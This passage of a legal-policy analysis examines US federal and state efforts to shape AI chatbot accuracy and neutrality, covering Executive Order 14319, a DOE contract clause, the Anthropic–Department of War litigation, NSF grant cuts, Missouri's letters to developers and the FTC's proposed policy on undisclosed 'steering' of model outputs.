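The order's account of DEI is harder to defend. It covers distorting facts about race or sex, as when an image generator changed the race of Vikings, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People dispute those concepts, and the order treats a model that incorporates them as less accurate. A law imposing that view on every chatbot would be viewpoint discrimination. The order avoids this problem by covering only federal purchases, and its preamble adds that government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar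 "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that at the signing Trump encouraged "all American companies" to join the government in rejecting "poisonous Marxism", which was lawful persuasion because he made no threat.

Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum known as M-26-04, repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Every vendor must provide:

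- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

If its planned use calls for it, an agency may ask for more information, including details of any training that affects factuality, scores on honesty and accuracy benchmarks, and the instructions a model follows when reliable information is incomplete. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. Vought told agencies, where practicable, to avoid demanding a model's parameters.

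These terms must appear in every new federal contract for a language model, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Agencies should also label the terms "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor first gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If its contract is then terminated, the vendor pays to remove its model from the agency's systems. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Vought also said that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, was developing sample transparency terms.

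### The Energy Department's clause

An agency still has to make the principles enforceable. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to contracting officers, includes a ready-made clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

Under the clause, a contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs". Those processes include selected data sources, suitable benchmarks and safeguards against hallucination. The contractor therefore promises to take care, but doesn't promise that every answer will be right. That is a sensible standard, since no current model avoids errors entirely. Separately, the letter tells officials to set minimum accuracy thresholds when they invite bids.

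If the department reports repeated or systemic inaccuracies in uses relevant to government, the contractor must correct them at its own expense, possibly by training the model further. If the contractor doesn't fix a material breach in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend some of the AI's functions, put a bad mark in the contractor's performance record, or end the contract. The same duties apply to subcontractors at every level, so they can cover a developer that never dealt with the department directly.

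The department decides whether an output is inaccurate, but its finding of a material breach must be reasonable. A contractor could dispute that finding, though probably only after it had begun to lose money.

The clause's two principles can also conflict. The neutrality term omits the exception for judgments that users can readily discover, although the letter's definitions include it. The term requires that default answers not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The claim that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and an accurate answer disadvantages it. A contractor that gave the claim equal weight would satisfy the neutrality term but make its answers less accurate. The sensible reading of "viewpoint" covers only political opinions, but a dispute over evidence can become political once a cabinet secretary takes a side.

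### What government may demand for its money

The constitutional starting point is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, federal rules that barred family planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federally funded project. The Court reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative. The clinics could still discuss abortion through separate projects that used other money. Later decisions treated the counselling in *Rust* as the government using private people to deliver its own message.

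This reasoning fits well when an agency buys a chatbot to answer questions on its behalf. The CDC could require such a chatbot to repeat the agency's statement that studies have "not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism. Patients would get a misleading answer, but the developer would have sold the government a way to express its own view.

The answer could differ if the government paid for independent advice. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded lawyers from challenging welfare laws on behalf of poor clients. Those lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government. If Congress funded a chatbot to help patients prepare disputes with federal health agencies, a rule requiring it to always agree with the agencies would look more like the one in *Velazquez* than the one in *Rust*.

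Funding conditions are most vulnerable when they control what a recipient says outside the funded work. Congress offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad only to groups that adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down that condition 6–2 because it required the groups to profess a belief that also bound them outside the funded work. By the same reasoning, an agency could not require a vendor to promise, as a condition of a contract, that its public chatbot will give the CDC's answer.

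The First Amendment also gives contractors some protection from retaliation when they criticise the government. The Supreme Court held this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), where a trash hauler in Kansas said that officials had ended his county contract because he had criticised them. Judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest as a customer, using a test developed for public employees in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968).

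### One model for everyone

The courts in these cases assumed that people can separate what the government funds from everything else. That is harder with a language model, because a developer may sell the same model to an agency, a hospital and a teenager.

A developer that receives a complaint about accuracy can change the system prompt for government users, which leaves everyone else's answers unchanged. It can also train a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Or it can retrain its general model, which avoids maintaining two versions but changes the answers the public gets.

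Executive Order 14319 covers how a developer builds a model, so a vendor could read it as applying to the base model behind both its public and government versions. The Energy Department's clause is constitutionally safer because it covers only systems provided under the contract.

A developer that chooses to give everyone the government's version has no obvious claim, because the contract didn't require it to. Its position would be stronger if it could not realistically maintain a second version. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that accepted federal grants. A station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not editorialise even with its private money, and the law gave it no way to separate privately funded editorials from its grant-funded work. A small developer with one model could argue that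 a federal accuracy requirement has the same effect. The government would reply that no law forbids a second version, and that the developer could resolve many complaints just by changing the prompt.

Most accuracy requirements that agencies set also benefit the public. If an agency's demand for fewer invented citations leads a developer to train its general model with a higher penalty for errors, other customers get fewer errors too, though they lose some correct guesses. Requirements about disputed answers can harm the public. Suppose the health department buys a chatbot for its clinics and complains that "studies show no link between vaccines and autism" is inaccurate. To save money, the developer changes its general model. Millions of people then get a worse answer, even though the department only specified its own product and the developer agreed. A user who sued would face the standing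 rules in *Murthy* and have to show that the government caused the change for everyone else.

Agencies could close much of this gap by adding two sentences to their contracts. One would always allow a vendor to limit corrections to the government's copy, and the other would bar officials from considering what the vendor's other products tell the public. Neither would make the government's own chatbot less accurate.

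### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most serious dispute so far between a developer and a federal buyer was about weapons and surveillance, not accuracy. It still shows how courts respond when the government uses contracts to pressure a developer over choices the developer considers essential.

In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's demand. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply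 Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. A formal designation followed on March 3. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026, far more than the agreement was worth.

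The company sued in two courts because Hegseth relied on two statutes, and actions under each are reviewed in a different court. It argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded the powers Congress had granted.

| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and a designation under a military procurement law | The exclusion of Claude under a broader 2018 supply chain law |
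| Was Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under that law? | No | Yes |
| Did the company's speech cause the penalty? | Yes | No, its refusal of a contract term did |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the government, 2–1 |

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. In the memorandum justifying the designation, the government blamed an escalating risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued it would have acted the same if the company had refused in silence. Lin rejected that argument because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic high security clearances.

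Lin also declined to apply the balancing test from *Umbehr* because the government uses contractual power when it ends a contract, but sovereign power when it bans private companies from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. She added that the government would lose even under that test, though it remained free to choose another AI vendor.

Judge Gregory Katsas took a different view in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion, according to passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for safety limits since its founding, and the department had kept giving it work. Officials acted only when the negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson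 dissented on the statute and did not reach the free-speech question.

The scope of the punishment is better evidence of its cause than the timing, which can't settle the dispute because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the government's position in the same public statement. A customer that only disliked a contract term could have stopped buying, and a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic goes well beyond that. This supports Lin's finding about the actions in her case, but it is weaker evidence in the D.C. Circuit, where the judges were reviewing a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

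For factuality training, the more important part of the D.C. Circuit's ruling may be its reading of the 2018 law. Under that law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts.

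On the majority's reading, training a model to abstain could become a supply chain problem. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks whether a building holds weapons. The model's best answer is 60% likely to be right, but its developer trained it to answer only above 75%, so it declines. This training makes the product more reliable but also denies the analyst a function. The government could exclude the model only after finding that national security required it and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. An adjustable threshold would usually be such a measure, though the majority did not require Hegseth to examine every possible use of Claude before cutting it off.

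Neither ruling protects a model's answers. Both courts treated Anthropic's public advocacy as the protected speech, and Lin expressly left the company's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination undecided. Either decision would therefore give only limited help to a developer that refuses to change its model's answer on vaccines. If the change affected only the department's copy, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that officials could stop buying the model. If officials demanded the change in the public version too, the developer could rely on *Alliance for Open Society*. The dispute over the "all lawful uses" term did not test that precedent, because the term concerned the department's own use of Claude.

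On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree. In the meantime, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department. A developer under pressure to change an answer might then comply without telling anyone.

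### Research on falsehood

While the administration was asking vendors for truthful models, it refused to fund some research on false information. Executive Order 14149, from January 2025, accused the previous administration of using the label "misinformation" to promote its own narrative on public questions, and barred agencies from spending money on unconstitutional censorship.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of computer science, adopted similar language that April. It said it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation if the results could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech and advance a preferred narrative. It ended hundreds of grants that spring, including grants for work on misinformation and on DEI.

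Researchers and states sued, with mixed results in 2025. In *Thakur v. Trump*, brought by University of California researchers, Judge Lin ordered the NSF and other agencies in June to restore grants. She found that cutting projects because of their connection to DEI was probably viewpoint discrimination. Her reasoning could help misinformation researchers, though that finding did not focus on their projects. In August a federal judge in Manhattan refused to restore NSF grants in a suit by several states, partly because he thought such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court took a similar view that month of terminated health research grants. Researchers who have to go to the claims court can seek money but are unlikely to get their projects back in time to finish them.

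Government doesn't have to fund every field, and in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) the Supreme Court gave it considerable room to choose among applicants, but it also warned that officials may not use subsidies to suppress ideas they consider dangerous. The government could easily defend spending less on misinformation studies and more on chip design, but it would have a hard time defending a decision to fund studies that find censorship and end those that find harm from false claims.

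As worded, the NSF policy should not affect most work on model factuality. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure, for example, doesn't restrict any citizen's speech. Automated fact-checking is more likely to be affected, because a program that checks a chatbot's answer against a set of documents can also check a person's post. A proposal's wording could matter too, since a grant officer looking for "misinformation" might flag a proposal to reduce medical misinformation from chatbots but not the same experiment titled "reducing hallucinations".

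In its AI Action Plan, published the same day as Executive Order 14319, the White House gave a similar instruction to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. That change would not necessarily affect factuality, because NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative AI covers hallucination under "confabulation" and misinformation separately under "information integrity".

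Like the CDC's edit to its web page, the deletion would not restrict private speech. But it could change what vendors have to do under their contracts, because the Energy Department's letter directs contractors to ensure that their AI systems comply with the NIST framework's guidance.

### A federal benchmark with no penalty

NIST could publish 1,000 factual questions, test the leading models on them and post the scores, without attaching any reward or punishment. That would almost certainly be lawful, for the same reason that the CDC may publish a fact sheet. Vought's memorandum wouldn't prevent it either, since it exempts agencies' work on testing standards for general use.

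Embarrassing a company with a low score is not in itself censorship. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films and objected that federal law classified them as "political propaganda". The Supreme Court upheld the label because he could still show the films. A developer would likewise be free to keep offering its chatbot after a federal finding that it was wrong on 40% of questions. The benchmark would become riskier if a regulator cited the score while hinting at an investigation, or if agencies refused to buy from a company because its public chatbot disagreed with the answer key on a disputed subject.

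Even a lawful benchmark could influence what the public hears, because developers compete on scores. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions concern vaccines, with 1 point for a correct answer and a loss of 3 for an error. If officials reverse the answer key for those questions, a model that had all 20 right drops from 20 points to −60 on them. That would be enough to change the ranking of two close rivals, and a developer could regain the points by training its model on the new key.

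NIST could reduce that risk by letting outside scientists choose the references, publishing the answer key and reporting errors separately from abstentions. It could also leave out questions on which officials have taken a side, but users especially need accurate answers to those. A better method would be to ask what identified sources found. For example, anyone can check the answer to "What did federal reviews conclude about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism?" against the reviews, and that answer doesn't change when a new secretary rewrites the web page.

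## The FTC's 2026 proposal on suppressing accuracy in AI systems

Officials can also try to influence a chatbot's answers through consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to mislead their customers. They only have to argue that the company promised accurate answers and that its chatbot did not give them, which requires no contract or new statute.

### Missouri's letters

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had responded when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) presented the answers as AI distorting the facts. His office announced that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Donald Trump last, although he had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords. It also accused Microsoft's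 Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but did not list it among the chatbots that ranked Trump last.

Bailey claimed authority under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a state law against false advertising and other deception. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he accused the companies of falsely claiming that their chatbots "ferret out facts" from the web and report them without bias. He demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input "in order to produce a deliberately curated response". This would certainly cover documents about factuality training, and Platformer pointed out that it could cover nearly everything a company has written about training a language model.

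A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so nobody can prove it false in the way *Milkovich* requires. The embassy move is a fact that someone might weigh, but it doesn't determine a president's place on the list. Above the Law's *State AG Angry That AI Doesn't Love Trump More* (2025) added that the Missouri law targets sellers who lie about a product, such as a dealer who hides a car's accident history, whereas a chatbot's answers are the product.

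Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not threaten enforcement to change how a company's product ranks a president. This limit follows from *Vullo*. Bailey knew the argument well because he had pursued Missouri's lawsuit over federal pressure on social media platforms. Platformer also noted that he had not written to Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had just called itself "MechaHitler".

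None of the four companies publicly defended its right to produce the rankings when the letters came out. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School explained that letters like these can succeed without a lawsuit, because the documents may embarrass a company and many companies would rather appease officials than fight them. If one of the four had quietly retrained its model, the public couldn't have known.

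### From an executive order to a policy statement

A year later the FTC proposed a more careful, nationwide version of the same idea. It was acting under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order gave the agency 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", but the agency took more than six months.

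On July 1, 2026, the FTC announced the proposal after its commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it (FTC, 2026). The Federal Register printed it on July 7 as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The public had until July 31 to comment. At the end of August the Register still listed the statement as proposed, and the Commission does not appear to have finalised it or brought a case based on the statement's theory by early December.

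A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads the law, without binding them or the courts. Companies still have reason to pay attention to this one. Unlike the CDC, the FTC can investigate AI developers, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Since 1983 the agency has used a three-part test for deception, which ICLE sets out in its comment:

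1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out, or does something else that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides or does about the product.

*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains how the Commission applies this test to training. In the Commission's view, AI companies have "explicitly and implicitly" told customers that their systems give the best outputs the technology allows. A company therefore misleads customers if it deliberately shapes its model's outputs toward some other objective, which the Commission calls steering, without telling them. The Commission thinks consumers can reasonably expect accuracy because they use AI to solve problems. If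 they are paying for accuracy, an undisclosed reduction in it would probably be material.

The Commission's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to give "ideologically motivated distortions" when answering factual questions, perhaps to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists others, including building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. On Steptoe's reading, the developer's motive doesn't matter, so giving in to public pressure or obeying a state law could be deceptive too.

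*A View From DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a passage in which the Commission accepts that users may expect a balance between accuracy and qualities such as brevity and clarity. Users may also ask for something inaccurate, such as a funny story.

### The exemption for hallucinations

Hallucinations alone would not violate Section 5 under the proposal. The Commission distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the technology's limits, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

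The distinction is less clear than it looks, because how often a model guesses depends partly on how the developer scored its answers in training. Suppose one developer does not penalise errors, and its model guesses at every question about a local election. Another penalises errors about elections heavily, so its model answers those questions only when it is more than 90% sure. The first model makes more false statements, but they look like hallucinations, which are exempt. The second model is more reliable, but it avoids a politically sensitive topic, which is one of the Commission's examples of steering, so its developer, unlike the first, would have to explain itself. It could reply that users expect some balance between answering and being right, and the passage about brevity and clarity would support that reply.

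A developer can also avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously telling users what it has done, for instance by stating that the system was built to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". Fine print would not be enough. The further the model departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Steptoe found little guidance on what would be adequate in practice.

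### A checkable claim and an inferred promise

The FTC already polices what AI companies say about their products. It has acted against DoNotPay over a chatbot sold as a "robot lawyer", against IntelliVision over facial recognition, against Evolv over weapons screening, and against Workado over a tool for detecting AI-written text. These cases concerned testable claims. Sayyed (2026), in a partly supportive comment on TechFreedom's website, considers it settled that Section 5 covers such express, falsifiable claims.

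Suppose a developer advertises that its model is "99% accurate" on medical questions. The FTC asks for the evidence, then tests the model on 1,000 questions of the kind the company used and finds 100 errors. A model that was right 99% of the time would make about 10, so chance can't explain the result. The company has misled its customers, and it can comply by withdrawing the advertisement.

The First Amendment allows the government to ban misleading advertising. It protects advertising mainly because advertising informs buyers, a reason the Supreme Court gave in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976) when it struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. A misleading advertisement misinforms them. The seller is also well placed to check claims about its own product.

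The theory in the proposed statement starts from a general impression instead of a figure, and the difference affects every step of a case:

| | "Our model is 99% accurate" | An inferred promise to aim at the truth |
|---|---|---|
| What the company told customers | A figure that someone can test | Little that is specific; the FTC infers the promise from marketing and the nature of the product |
| Who chose the yardstick | The company, when it made the claim | The FTC, afterwards |
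| What shows a violation | Results that fall short of the figure | Training toward an objective that users would not expect |
| How to comply | Change the advertisement | Change the model, or add a prominent notice |

A chatbot's answer about autism is not advertising, even if the user pays for the chatbot. If a court treats the answer as speech, it gets full First Amendment protection even when it is false. So although the inferred promise concerns a product, enforcing it would reach speech that the FTC could not regulate directly. TechFreedom (2026) argues that the agency has mostly avoided First Amendment problems by staying well within its authority over commerce.

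The Commission could reply that it would judge only whether the developer hid an objective, not whether an answer was true. That defence works in some cases. Suppose a supplement company secretly pays a developer to make its model recommend a vitamin. The FTC can prove the payment from bank records without evaluating the vitamin. The agency routinely handles undisclosed payments for endorsements.

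The defence fails for the Commission's main example. A developer that trained its model to discuss slavery more in answers about the American founding will say that the change made those answers more accurate. The Commission cannot call the change a distortion without first deciding what an undistorted answer would contain.

### The case for the proposal

The Commission's best argument is about trust. A user who asks a single question can't tell that a developer has slanted the answer, and may never put it to a rival chatbot. The Commission cites a developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. That figure measures how much people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about the developer's objectives. Many answers are also too trivial to be worth checking.

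In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, also argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a matter of consumer protection as people come to depend on them for financial, legal and medical help. But it considers the proposal incomplete.

Hidden steering does seem to happen. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), oppose the proposal, but their joint comment gives good examples of such steering in Grok. After one update, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and after another it praised Musk extravagantly. The groups believe that people at xAI altered its outputs in ways users would not have expected. They also say the FTC never investigated, which makes them doubt that it would apply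 the policy evenly.

Supporters can add that the remedy is mild, since a developer may keep any slant it discloses to its users. On paper, that is much less restrictive than a ban on slanted answers. ICLE, which wants substantial revisions, credits the Commission with relying on its power over deception rather than unfair practices. An unfairness case would have to treat the false answer itself as the injury, which would be hard to defend under *Alvarez*.

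### What the companies promised

ICLE reviewed what developers tell their customers and found few promises of accuracy that they could break. OpenAI has written that accuracy "will never reach 100%". The terms of service for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all warn that outputs may be wrong, and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", which ICLE would classify as puffery, the vague boasting that no reasonable buyer treats as a factual claim.

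These warnings would defeat a claim that developers promised perfect accuracy, but they are much weaker against the theory the Commission proposes. A "may contain errors" warning tells users about accidental mistakes but doesn't disclose that the developer deliberately trained the model to slant certain answers. ICLE concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive statement or omission.

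The lack of evidence about consumers is a bigger weakness in the FTC's case. In their joint comment, the groups point out that the FTC cites no survey, consumer study or complaint data showing that people expect models to have no undisclosed objectives, though it requires companies to substantiate their own claims. They add that developers advertise different qualities. Anthropic has described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", while xAI has promised "unfiltered answers", and some customers presumably choose between the two products for that reason.

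### Who decides what counts as distortion

Critics with technical knowledge dispute that a developer could simply leave a model alone. ZwillGen argues that a model has no neutral setting, and the joint comment adds that developers can't produce a useful model without judging which answers are better. All training therefore steers a model, including the training that makes it factual.

This is a good objection to any rule that measures steering from an unaltered baseline, but some steering may still deceive. Every newspaper edits too, and one that secretly sold its front page would mislead its readers. The objection does mean that the Commission has to say which changes made a model's answers worse, not just show that a developer changed them. The Commission concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

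The joint comment makes the constitutional argument through an analogy to newspapers. In its hypothetical, an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that a paper with an undisclosed ideological objective must either change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. Few people would call that consumer protection. The analogy depends on treating a developer's training choices as editing, as *Moody* treated a platform's rules about posts, and no appeals court has yet done that for a chatbot.

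The groups also argue that the policy discriminates by viewpoint. Even a rule against every undisclosed objective would be content-based, they say, but the Commission went further by choosing "equity" and the correction of historical injustices as its examples, both from one side of politics. They add that the policy extends Executive Order 14319's objections to DEI from models the government buys to the private market.

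ACLU (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union's comment to the agency, reaches the same conclusion from *Moody*. Its example of an editorial choice is close to factuality training. OpenAI instructs ChatGPT in its published rules to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources", so someone at OpenAI had to decide which sources are reliable.

The joint commenters argue that requiring a disclosure instead of a change to the model would not remove the problem. They would accept requirements to disclose some facts, such as a model's training sources or existing system prompt. They object to making a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, because a developer that believes its answers are accurate would have to admit to something it denies.

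The groups also call the policy a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. That label doesn't fit well, since no developer would need the FTC's permission to release a model. Their warning about jawboning is more convincing. A company that can't tell what the standard requires, and knows that an investigation would be expensive, may change its model before the FTC brings a case, and the agency would then never have to defend its theory in court.

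### Colorado's law and preemption

The executive order targeted state laws, and the Commission chose Colorado as its example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado's original AI law, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", was no longer on the books by the time of the proposal. A revised law, SB 26-189, replaced it on May 14, 2026. The Commission argues that such a law pushes companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, outcomes that hurt one group more than another even if nobody intended them.

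The revised law is narrower than that description suggests. From January 2027 it will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. It does not cover a chatbot answering a parent's question about vaccines. According to the joint comment, developers must document the covered tools, and businesses that use them must notify the people affected. The law divides fault between developers and users in lawsuits under existing discrimination law, but a developer is liable only for uses it intended or promoted.

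The Commission is right that liability gives developers a reason to adjust their tools, and some adjustments can reduce accuracy. For example, a tool might predict perfectly who will repay a loan. Of 100 applicants in one group, 80 would repay, and of 100 in another, 70 would. If the lender had to approve 75 from each group, it would turn away 5 people who would have repaid and lend to 5 who would not, making 10 of the 200 decisions wrong. But the joint comment's description of the Colorado law mentions no requirement for equal approval rates.

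Removing bias can also make a tool more accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. NCLC, a consumer law centre that represents low-income clients, says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC's view contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil rights groups urged the agency to withdraw the proposal.

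The ACLU thinks the deeper mistake is treating these tools as speech. Refusing to hire someone is conduct, and in *Pittsburgh Press* (1973) the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from listing job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, because the discrimination the columns served was illegal. The FTC has relied on a similar distinction. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it acted against RealPage over tenant-screening reports that wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records. That law requires care about accuracy, and courts have upheld it as a regulation of commercial speech. It covers reports about identifiable people. A landlord buys such a report to make a particular decision, and someone can check it against court records.

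The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is the weakest part of the proposal. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the Commission reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. This is an argument for conflict preemption, which courts find when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. ICLE, a critic of state AI regulation, knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also obeying Section 5.

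The Commission's own remedy, a prominent notice, undermines its argument. If the notice stops steering from being deceptive, a company that follows Colorado's law can also satisfy the Commission by posting it. Steptoe mentions this option in its advice to businesses. Colorado could create a conflict by forbidding the notice, but the Commission has not identified any state law that does.

The proposal's legal support is also weak. The only preemption case it cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), concerned natural gas, which Congress had put under detailed federal control, whereas states have regulated deceptive business practices alongside the FTC for decades. The joint comment also cites *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), in which an appeals court threw out the communications regulator's order against an internet provider because the regulator had relied partly on its own policy statement,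 which could not give it new powers. Executive Order 14365 calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if Section 5 already overrode them.

The Commission has a constitutional argument against some state laws. It wrote, in a footnote that ICLE quotes, that a state could not restrict truthful speech merely because the speech might lead someone else to discriminate. That is probably right when the speech is a chatbot's answer and not a hiring decision. But the First Amendment also binds the FTC, and ICLE complains that the agency largely avoids asking how the amendment would limit its own enforcement.

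### A model that follows medical consensus

Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as accurate and trains it to follow the medical consensus on vaccines. The developer uses the pediatricians' statement as its reference, rewards the answer "studies show no link between vaccines and autism", and doesn't tell users about this training. The FTC's theory could either protect this developer or punish it.

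The theory would protect the developer if the Commission agreed that the answer was accurate, because the training would then serve the objective users expect and there would be nothing to disclose. The evidence supports the answer. The joint comment cites a World Health Organization committee that reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The theory could even defend the developer against a state law that ordered chatbots to call the question unsettled, since the Commission could say that the law required companies to alter truthful outputs.

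The Commission could also start from the CDC's position that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. The developer would then appear to have trained its model to put loyalty to the medical establishment ahead of the facts. It would have failed to disclose this and broken its advertised promise that the model was "accurate." Federal law would then override a state law that required chatbots to follow the medical consensus.

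The rest of the deception test would not reliably protect the developer. Under the second part, the developer has a good argument that most people who ask a chatbot a medical question probably expect mainstream medicine. But the Commission bases its theory on its own view of what consumers expect, not on surveys. An answer that affects whether parents vaccinate a child would also easily seem material.

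The exemption for hallucinations makes the result stranger. A careless competitor whose model sometimes invents a link between vaccines and autism would be exempt because the company did not intend the error. But the developer that read the studies and deliberately trained its model to report them correctly would be steering it, as the Commission uses the term.

The same deliberate choice would strengthen the developer's First Amendment claim in court, but few developers would want to test this. An investigation could take years, whereas a developer would need only one round of training to make the model say "studies have not ruled out a link" instead.

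None of this would prevent an ordinary deception case. If the developer had advertised that it gave no special weight to any medical organisation's views, the advertisement would be a lie about how it trained the model. The FTC could prove that from the training records without taking a position on autism.

A developer can lower its risk by disclosing which medical organisations its chatbot relies on for answers about vaccines. The disclosure is true, takes almost no effort and lets users look elsewhere if they distrust those sources. It might not satisfy a Commission that wanted the company to admit that it put another objective ahead of accuracy, but it would make it much harder to argue that the company had hidden anything.

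## Defamation suits over AI hallucinations

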